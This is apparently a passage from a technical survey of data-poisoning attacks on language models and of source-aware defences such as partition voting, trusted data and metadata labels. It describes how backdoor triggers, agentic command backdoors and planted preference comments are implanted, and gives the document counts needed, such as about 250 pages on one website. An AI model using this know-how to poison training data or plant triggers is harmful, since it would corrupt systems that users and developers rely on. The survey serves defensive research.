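The error floors limit how far an adversary can move a whole distribution, or a classifier's error rate over all its inputs. For a language model, the closest equivalent is average quality on ordinary text, which small amounts of poison barely affect. But attackers usually want to change what a model writes about one subject or after one phrase, and they can fully succeed while the average stays almost the same.

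### A limit on average damage

Suppose a fraction β of the documents in a merged corpus comes from an adversary, and a model fits the corpus perfectly. If honest documents follow a distribution p and the adversary's follow a distribution v, the model gives a document x the probability

q(x) = (1−β)p(x) + βv(x)

The last term is never negative, so q(x) is at least (1−β)p(x). Whatever the adversary writes, the probability of any honest document stays at least 1−β times what it would be without the adversary.

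Perplexity is one divided by the probability that a model gives to a text, averaged over texts as a geometric mean. For whole documents, the model's perplexity on honest text is therefore at most

1/(1−β)

times that of a perfect model of the honest documents alone. For β = 0.01, this is an increase of about 1 per cent.

Researchers usually quote perplexity per token, which rises far less than the perplexity of a whole document. A 1 per cent increase for a document of 840 tokens, the average length of a web document in the *Olmo 3* pool, is about 0.001 per cent per token. The poison matters mostly at the start of a document, because a perfect model can practically rule out the adversary as the source after a few honest words.

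The damage reaches the limit only if the poison looks nothing like honest text, in which case the damage is roughly proportional to β. Poison that resembles honest text does less. Suppose each honest document is either "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and every adversarial document is "yes". The model then predicts "yes" with probability ½ + β/2, and its perplexity on honest documents rises by a fraction of only about β²/2, or 0.005 per cent for β = 0.01.

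### Measured damage to average quality

Real models don't fit their corpus perfectly, so poison could damage them more than this. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the damage by training models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text from C4 with varying shares of poison. The poison was gibberish in one set of runs and French translations of English documents in another. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, training schedule and number of tokens.

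The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cβᵃ

where β is now the poisoned share of tokens. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks when there is less poison. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage, and if a is 2, it does a hundredth. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and over the course of training.

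This is surprising because Halder and colleagues also proved that smooth training problems generally give an exponent of exactly 2. The clean model minimizes the loss on clean data, and poison moves the model away from this minimum by a distance proportional to β. A smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance. With a single parameter θ, a clean loss of h(θ−θ₀)²/2 and a pull of strength g from the poison, the model moves by about βg/h and the clean loss rises by about β²g²/(2h).

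This result doesn't hold for a perfect model when the poison looks nothing like honest text. The best clean model gives such poison a probability of zero, which puts it at the edge of the range of possible models rather than at a point where the loss is flat. The result also fails for a model whose training stops early, because the loss still slopes at that point. This adds a term proportional to β, so the damage is a sum of β and β² terms. Over a narrow range of poison rates, such a sum can look like a single power between 1 and 2, so the fitted exponents alone are weak evidence for anything more unusual.

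Halder and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which rare examples carry much of what a model learns. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any single example at τ. A high cap preserves more of the honest information in rare examples, but it also lets each poisoned example do more harm. If the error from capping honest examples falls as τ^(−r) and the effect of the poison grows as βτ^s, the best compromise gives an exponent of

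a = 2r/(r + s)

which need not be a whole number.

They solved a simplified version exactly. Each training example carries information about only one of many parameters, and the probability that an example's size exceeds u falls as u^(−q), so extreme examples are common when q is small. The damage scales as the amount of poison raised to an exponent that depends on how much data there is per parameter. With plenty of data, every parameter gets a little poison mixed with many honest examples, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With only a few examples per parameter, most parameters get no poison, but the few that do are badly wrong, and the exponent is q/(q+2). For q = 3, the exponents are 1.33 and 0.6, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 460 in the first case and about 16 in the second.

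Ordinary language-model training has no cap chosen to suit the amount of poison. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time plays the same role. Training quickly settles the combinations of parameters that strongly affect the loss and barely moves the rest. Poison gains most of its influence through the rest as training continues. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters showed the kind of heavy tail this explanation requires. But the derivation matches the training time to the amount of poison, whereas a developer fixes the training time without knowing that amount. Halder and colleagues present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

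### Contexts too rare to protect

A small change to the whole distribution can completely change a rare part of it. A context is any text that comes before what a model has to write, such as a question about a particular laboratory. If a context makes up a share c of honest text, replacing everything that follows it moves the whole distribution by at most c in total variation distance. So a guarantee that an estimate is within distance d of the truth does not protect contexts rarer than d. For more common contexts, it limits the error in what follows to d/c.

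With β = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the floor for nearly fair coins is about 0.000035, so even the best guarantee of this kind would not cover contexts rarer than about 1 in 28,000. In the *Olmo 3* pool of 9.67 billion web documents, it would not cover any subject that appears in fewer than about 340,000 documents, which probably includes most companies, products and people.

The earlier calculation for rare events is sharper. It shows that an adversary can capture a context if it controls more sources than there are honest sources mentioning that context. For the same β and n, the vulnerable contexts are those that appear in fewer than about 1 in a million documents, or about 10,000 documents in the pool. A learner that tracks sources could therefore, in principle, protect many contexts that the first calculation does not count as safe.

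As with the obscure laboratory, honest sources that never mention the context don't help, however many there are.

Targeted damage can also depend on the dialect of a prompt. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic, stereotyped replies. With 1 per cent poison, or about 40 examples, the smaller model's replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little. A test mostly in standard English would have missed this harm, which speakers of the dialect would have triggered by writing as they usually do.

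### An attacker who knows the question

Learning theory has a model for targeted attacks. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025), a sample-level adversary sees the training samples and one test example, then alters a fraction β of the samples only to make the learner get that example wrong.

When honest labels contain no mistakes, the lowest possible error against a targeted adversary is of order βV, where V is the VC dimension, while an ordinary adversary can force an error only of order β. To see where the factor V comes from, suppose there are V rare kinds of email, each making up about a fraction β of all mail. An ordinary adversary has enough false labels to contradict the honest ones on only one kind. Because a targeted adversary knows which kind will come up in the test, it can use all its false labels on that kind, so a test email of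 any of the V kinds can be misclassified.

With noisy labels, a learner that always gives the same answer to the same data can be made to fail almost every time. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. Without poisoning, it's wrong half the time. An adversary who already knows the next toss only has to make most of the recorded tosses show the opposite side. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so changing 100 tosses, or 1 per cent, makes the learner wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

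A learner can do much better by randomizing. It can raise the probability of answering "heads" gradually as the share of heads goes from a little below one half to a little above, instead of switching abruptly at one half. The adversary's few changes then shift that probability only slightly. A wider transition gives more protection but causes more mistakes on coins that are slightly biased. The best width is about √β, which makes the excess risk also of order √β.

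For a class with VC dimension V, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest possible excess risk is of order

√(βV)

apart from logarithmic factors, and never more than 1. If the data cover 100 equally common subjects and the adversary can alter 0.01 per cent of the samples, it can alter 1 per cent of those on the target subject. The excess risk is then of order 0.1, a thousand times β. More data doesn't help, because for any learner there is a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes. Surprisingly, hiding the learner's random choices isn't necessary: a suitably designed learner has the same guarantee when the adversary can see them in advance.

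The formula allows complete failure once βV reaches 1. For β = 0.01 per cent, this happens at 10,000 subjects, and people ask language models about far more than that. But the theory assumes stronger attackers than those on the web, who have to choose their targets before training and usually can't edit honest pages. It also doesn't use source labels.

### Triggers that no honest source uses

In merged training, the model counts documents instead of sources. Suppose H honest documents and A poisoned ones contain a context once each, and only the poisoned ones continue in the attacker's way. A model that fits the corpus perfectly will then continue in the attacker's way with probability

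A/(A + H)

If a subject has 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 honest ones, 20 per cent of the documents on it are poisoned. Ten times as many honest documents on that subject would lower the share to 2.4 per cent, but ten times as many on other subjects would not change it.

A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that no honest document contains. H is then zero and the probability is 100 per cent, however large the corpus. According to the formula, one poisoned document would be enough. Real models need more than one, but how many depends on how fast they learn, and extra honest text shouldn't protect them.

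Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this during pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

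An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, roughly the point at which the text becomes noticeably garbled. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

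All 250 pages could sit on one website. In the batch model, that would be one registered domain out of 33.1 million, or a β of 0.000003 per cent. A limit on average error does not protect against an adversary this small, because the limit can hold even when the backdoor works every time.

In further experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the behaviour when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because it has to adjust to the poison over several steps.

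In one fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. The argument about triggers predicts this large effect. A hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the number. Across their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost not at all. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

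Clean data weakened backdoors when it came after the poison instead of being mixed with it. Further pretraining on clean data slowly eroded the backdoor that made the model switch to German. In a fine-tuning experiment, a different backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison removed almost all of that effect.

Training that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much faster. Fifty to a hundred examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it this precisely, but ordinary safety training might contradict some backdoors by chance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model.

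### Changing a preference

Attackers may also want to bias a model on a topic that honest people write about. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained made-up comments favouring one company over a competitor, using three pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without these comments did so a little over half the time.

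Poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. At 0.001 per cent, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest. This might seem to show that larger models are easier to poison, but they also trained on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens. Multiplying share by training length allows a comparison of models that saw similar amounts of poison:

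| Poisoned tokens, roughly | Model size | Poisoned share | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
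| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |

After pretraining, the shift follows the number of poisoned tokens fairly closely, even when the poisoned share of the corpus differs by a factor of ten. This is a little unexpected, because a larger corpus also contains more honest pages that mention these companies. Honest pages may compare the two companies directly so rarely that the poison still dominates. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

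The last column shows the shift after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. This stage used no poisoned data, and it removed most of the shift in the larger models. With 0.1 per cent poison, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shifts at the three poison rates were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. They didn't grow steadily with the poison rate, so some of what remains may be noise.

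The effect also depended on the comments' format. Real comments are usually plain text, without labels such as "Q" and "A". Comments in this form shifted the largest model by 18.2 points after pretraining but had no measurable effect after instruction tuning.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a full training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with 0.1 per cent poison. They then used clean data to train the models to carry out requests by running commands on a computer, first by imitating good examples, then by learning from preferred answers, and finally by practising tasks with automatic scoring. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

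One trigger was a type of file path that could appear in ordinary requests. With this trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure for 32 attempts was only 10.5 per cent. The wording of the poison also mattered, as a different style of document achieved only 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger.

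The poisoning did not show up in average measures. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On a separate test of ordinary requests, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command.

With less poison, the effect nearly vanished. Hu and colleagues ran these tests with the rare-string trigger, training each model once:

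| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
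| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents had no effect on models of any of the three sizes. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents on the two smaller models, and the finished agents again never produced the command.

These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour directly after pretraining. The poisoned documents here were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But the results show that 250 documents isn't a universal threshold. A gibberish backdoor is about the easiest kind to teach, and an attacker who wants an agent to take a particular action after clean training may need hundreds of times as much text.

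Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains the differences in the table. The same 50,000 documents worked far better on the middle model than on the other two, and they worked poorly on the smallest model even though their share was largest there. Chance probably accounts for much of this. At 0.1 per cent poison, success rates with this trigger ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent across three otherwise identical 4-billion-parameter models.

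Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor through clean training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of an implanted preference. The two experiments differ in model size, behaviour and later training, so it's hard to say which difference explains the opposite results. Instruction tuning may teach a model to give balanced answers about companies without changing what it has learned about an unusual trigger.

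### Fixed count or fixed share

An attack that needs a fixed number of documents gets easier as corpora grow, because there are more places to put them, while one that needs a fixed share requires the attacker to write more. The formula A/(A + H), the attacker's share of the text on a subject, suggests that both cases can occur. With a new trigger, no honest documents compete with the attacker's, and the number of poisoned documents matters. If honest people also write about the subject, the competing text grows with the corpus, and the attacker needs a fixed share of the text on that subject.

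Fine-tuning experiments mostly support the claim that planting a trigger takes a fixed number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that made an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. The clean data kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned data for the model to learn the behaviour, but no more than the amount of clean data, because otherwise the behaviour also appears without the trigger and exposes the attack.

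*Hubble* (2025) is a set of models for studying memorization. Its developers trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted passages. In contrast to the backdoor results, models memorized the same passages less well in the larger corpus, an effect the developers call dilution. The difference might arise because a model has to remember each passage separately, and later training can overwrite it, whereas all the documents for a backdoor teach the same simple rule. But the experiments weren't designed to compare memorization with backdoors.

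Adding clean data can even make poison stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

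The proposed explanation is that every poisoned list involves both the name and the number task, so training on those lists alone can't determine which of the two the hidden trait belongs to. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leads training to link the trait to the name. The same thing happened in a simple image classifier with a white patch as the trigger. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised the attack's success from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

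In a training set of fixed size, the German backdoor was strongest when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were. So neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples alone predicts the effect, although Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor required a minimum number. Clean data helped the attacker only if it closely resembled the poison, and adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect. Most of a web corpus is unrelated to any particular piece of poison, so clean data probably helps attackers more in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

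For the simplest backdoors, it makes little practical difference whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. The final *Olmo 3* mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used. To make a model trained on it produce gibberish, an attacker would need 250 documents if the number is fixed, or about 5,700 if the share is fixed, which could still fit on a single website.

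The strongest agent backdoor took about 100 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, or roughly 500,000 short documents. That number would be enough for a corpus of any size if the attack needs a fixed count of documents, but if it needs a fixed share of the corpus, the *Olmo 3* mix would require about 30 million. Both estimates are extrapolations, since none of these poisoning experiments used more than 500 billion tokens.

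## Training methods that make use of source labels

In theory, a learner that keeps track of sources can limit an adversary's influence far better than one that pools all its data, but standard pretraining ignores where documents came from. Several other training methods use source labels. None of them provides the theory's guarantees for large language models, though some can protect the answers to individual questions, which a limit on average error cannot do.

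### Why the theory's filters do not scale up

The filters that come closest to the error floor search for the event on which some batches look most suspicious. Jain and Orlitsky's fast version needs a table with a row and a column for every possible outcome. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^4,200 different documents of 840 tokens, so nobody could build such a table for whole documents.

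The trust rule of Konstantinov and colleagues compares sources by their discrepancy, the largest gap in error rate that any classifier shows between them. To measure this for language models, the learner would have to train a model to do as well as possible on one website and as badly as possible on another, and repeat this for every pair of websites. The measurements would also be useless for identifying hostile websites, because a large model can memorize one website and fail on almost any other, so nearly every pair would have close to the maximum discrepancy.

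Methods that work on a larger scale give up this search. Most of them need something extra in return, such as trusted data.

### Comparison with trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, gave the learner a small reference dataset that it knows to be clean. The learner measures the discrepancy dᵢ between each source i and the reference data. It then chooses weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimize

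Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of samples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference data, and the second favours using as much data as possible. The learner sets λ by testing different values on the reference data. A very large λ gives the same result as merged training, while a λ near zero puts all the weight on the closest source.

Suppose ten sources supply 100 samples each and λ is 1. If five have a discrepancy of 0.1 and five have 0.5, the second five get no weight. If the second five instead have a discrepancy of 0.11, they get nearly three quarters as much weight as the others, because the benefit of the extra data outweighs the slightly higher discrepancy.

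Konstantinov and Lampert proved that the method's excess risk is at most twice the weighted average discrepancy, plus terms for chance error. Unlike the trust rule, the method doesn't need an honest majority. In one set of experiments, the learner had 500 trusted images of animals and 59 other sources of 500 images each, some of them corrupted in one of six ways. With 30 corrupted sources, the method clearly beat training on all the sources merged in 370 of 510 comparisons and was never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as training on the trusted images alone.

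Trusted data could settle the earlier case of the obscure laboratory, where one owner's websites outnumber the honest ones. The two groups describe the laboratory so differently that 20 trusted pages would show which group to believe. But those pages have to be about that laboratory, and a developer would need an enormous trusted dataset to cover every subject that an attacker might choose. Trusted data also has chance errors. With 100 samples, an estimated frequency is typically off by up to 0.05, so the learner can't detect smaller deviations in a source.

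The quality classifiers in today's pipelines are similar to this method but take less compute. As Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, many developers use simple models to select text that resembles high-quality sources such as Wikipedia. These sources serve as the reference data, and one fixed classifier replaces the search over all classifiers.

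A quality classifier scores each document on how it is written, so a well-written false document can score as high as a true one. When developers publish their classifiers, attackers can test their text on them before posting it, and Graf and colleagues assume that attackers will do so.

### Separate models that vote

Another approach is to divide the training set into partitions, train one classifier on each, and return the answer with the most votes (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *Deep Partition Aggregation*). Adding or removing one training example changes only one partition, so it can change only one vote.

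This gives a guarantee, called a certificate, for each answer. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, an attacker who influences fewer than (a − b)/2 partitions can't change the result. Suppose nine models vote on whether a laboratory makes weapons, and "no" wins by seven to two. The certificate covers any two partitions, because changing two votes still leaves "no" ahead by five to four. An attacker who influences three partitions could reverse the result.

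Levine and Feizi assign each example to a partition separately, so the owner of one website could put a page in every partition. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense via Consensus* that a limit on the number of poisoned examples doesn't suit an adversary who corrupts everything a source supplies. A learner with source labels can solve both problems by assigning whole websites to partitions, for example by a fixed function of their domain names. The certificate is then stated in terms of poisoned websites, and someone who poisons every page of one website can change only one vote.

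The certificate doesn't require honest websites to be alike, or their pages to be independent. It also covers rare questions and triggers. If the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments were all on one website, they would affect only one of the models.

The main cost is that each model sees only a fraction of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates the largest workable number of partitions by dividing the size of the dataset by the amount of data that one model needs. For the 5.9 trillion tokens of *Olmo 3*, the trade-off would look like this, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and $10 per domain:

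| Partitions | Tokens per model | Parameters per model | Domains that could overturn a unanimous vote | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 295 billion | 15 billion | about 10 | $100 |
| 100 | 59 billion | 3 billion | about 50 | $500 |
| 500 | 12 billion | 600 million | about 250 | $2,500 |

Even 250 domains are less than 0.001 per cent of the 33.1 million in a recent crawl, so the certificate tolerates a far smaller share of hostile sources than the batch theory does. The certificate is pessimistic, though, because it assumes a single hostile website can completely control its partition's model. Each of the 500 models here would match the smallest model Souly and colleagues tested, in which 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor. If it takes 250 documents to backdoor each model, an attacker would have to get about 62,500 into the right partitions to win the vote.

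Planted comments are harder to stop. If they appeared on nearly 1 per cent of all documents, every partition would contain some, and the certificate would guarantee nothing.

A language model writes a long sequence of tokens, and changing one affects all later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on each token in turn. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular one. Suppose nine models give five votes to one harmless answer, four to another and none to a harmful one. An attacker who controls one partition can change the winner, but needs four to make the harmful answer win outright.

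In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a particular wrong tool. But running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require hardware for 500 models.

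Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. With 20 partitions and one altered example, simple voting certified only about the first six tokens of an answer against any change. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the certificate by adding a second round of voting between the two leading answers. This extended the certified text to about eight tokens in Ghitu and Wicker's tests.

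Voting also helped when the attack was too large for any certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of a dataset of human preferences, enough to affect all 20 partitions. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time against that model but only 5.7 per cent against the ensemble. This may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, too few to learn the behaviour reliably.

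All these experiments with language models used fine-tuning. The models shared a pretrained base, so the certificates don't cover poison already in the pretraining corpus.

### Learning only what several sources teach

Narang and colleagues use agreement between sources to train a single model, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model, called a teacher, on each source's data. The teachers then jointly generate new answers to all the training prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model is trained on these answers.

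The method assumes that the learner knows which source each example came from, and that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. For example, if three of four suppliers teach a model to answer politely, at most two can teach it to promote the same product.

At each token, one version of the method takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each option, then rescales these minimums to sum to 1. Suppose the only options are "Eagle" and "Sure". The first teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The minimums are 0.01 and 0.1, which become about 0.09 and 0.91 after rescaling. Averaging would instead give "Eagle" a probability of about 0.46.

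Another version compares the teachers with the base model and accepts a change in a probability only if all teachers move it in the same direction. If the base model also gave "Eagle" 0.01, the second teacher hasn't changed that probability, so it stays at 0.01.

Narang and colleagues tested the method on three combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour:

| Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour | Wanted behaviour in the final model | Unwanted behaviour in the final model |
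|---|---|---|---|
| Ending answers with a joke | Starting answers with a word specific to one source | 94.1% | 0% |
| Ending answers with a joke | Favouring pandas or eagles, learned from lists of numbers | 86.2% | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| Recognizing what a user's request is for | Giving bad medical advice | 86.4–87.5% | 2.5–5.0% |

In the third test, the base model recognized only 65.8 per cent of requests correctly. The method worked even when three of the four teachers had trained on bad medical advice, because it required all four to support a change. Merged training also taught the wanted behaviours but kept more of the unwanted ones.

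Requiring unanimity fails when one source doesn't teach the wanted behaviour. When only three of four sources included jokes, the teachers together produced none in 128 answers. When the support of only three teachers was required, they produced jokes in 104 answers, and the final model did so in 115. In the medical test, though, this looser rule allowed more bad answers. Out of 80 answers, 1 was bad with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

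Different wording can also hide agreement between sources. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the teachers included a joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Comparing the meaning of short continuations instead of exact tokens raised this to 111.

These tests are encouraging but small. The researchers constructed all the sources themselves, and the good medical teachers differed from one another only in their random training seed, as did the bad ones. Narang and colleagues didn't test adversaries who adapt to the method, and they acknowledge that one actor posing as several sources could manufacture agreement. The web also has far too many websites for each to have its own teacher. A developer could sort them into a few large groups, but an attacker with websites in every group could then influence every teacher.

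### Giving the model the source's name

A developer can label each training document with its source instead of removing suspicious text. Gao and colleagues put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training. They left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it.

With this method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens scored an average of 56.7 per cent on ten tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 per cent with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well. The labels therefore only had to show which documents came from the same source, and didn't have to convey anything about that source, such as Wikipedia's reputation.

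Later work supports the finding that these labels can help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models learned to predict their training text faster when each document began with its web address. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only detailed labels speed up training. With detailed labels in front of each document, models needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that such labels can make a model worse at inferring from a short prompt what kind of text it is reading.

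Source names could reduce the conflict between honest sources, since a model that knows the source can learn to predict each one separately. They might also confine the effects of some poison to prompts that mention the hostile website, much as the hidden German in Clarke and colleagues' work became tied to the name Michael. But Gao and colleagues measured general performance and toxicity, not resistance to poisoning, and the method comes with no guarantees. The model still trains on every poisoned document, and in the last tenth of training it sees documents without their labels.

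Source labels would protect a model better if it learned which ones to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether models learn this. The training text used random codes in place of famous people's names. It included definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

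The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. The model absorbed more from definitions with the previously reliable tag. The difference was small and appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, definitions with a new tag had even more influence than those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In principle, an attacker could exploit this kind of learning by publishing accurate pages so that the model treats the source as reliable, then adding false ones.

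Models seem to make little use of a source's reliability when answering questions. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure. How far a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at taking reliability into account, though the newest model tested was GPT-5.

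The models did have some idea of which outlets were reliable, since their ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with a score combining several established ratings. They also took an outlet's reliability somewhat more into account after rating it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes similar views about eight news outlets in models that read images as well as text, and warns that attackers could exploit these views to launder content. Both studies concern sources that a model sees in a prompt, so they don't show how much it learns from each source during training.

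Source labels can also help after training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns a tag for each training dataset and, when a special token precedes the prompt, names the dataset its answer came from. This can help a developer find and remove bad data, but only after someone has noticed the bad behaviour. If an attacker had planted a comment in one of the datasets, the model would name that dataset rather than the attacker.

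### Filtering before training

Cleaning a corpus once before publishing it can protect everyone who trains on it. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, study how well one filter can serve many different learners. They judge a filter by the worst result that any learner in a given set gets from the filtered data.

One proven guarantee applies to learners that estimate an average from data in which a fraction ε is corrupted. Some of these learners behave like a median, which extreme values hardly affect, and others more like an ordinary mean. A simple filter that deletes the highest and lowest values limits the worst squared error to the sum of two terms. The first grows with ε, and the second grows as the learners become more like an ordinary mean. The guarantee is therefore weak for a learner that averages everything, which is roughly how pretraining treats tokens.

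Minchev and colleagues also construct a case in which one learner can get an accurate result but no filter protects the whole set of learners. They define the "price" of the approach as the average loss from using one filter for all learners instead of the best filter for each. Their framework doesn't use source labels, but a publisher who keeps the labels in the corpus lets each developer filter further by source, which might reduce this loss.

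Graf and colleagues propose filters that do use information about where text came from, though they didn't test them:

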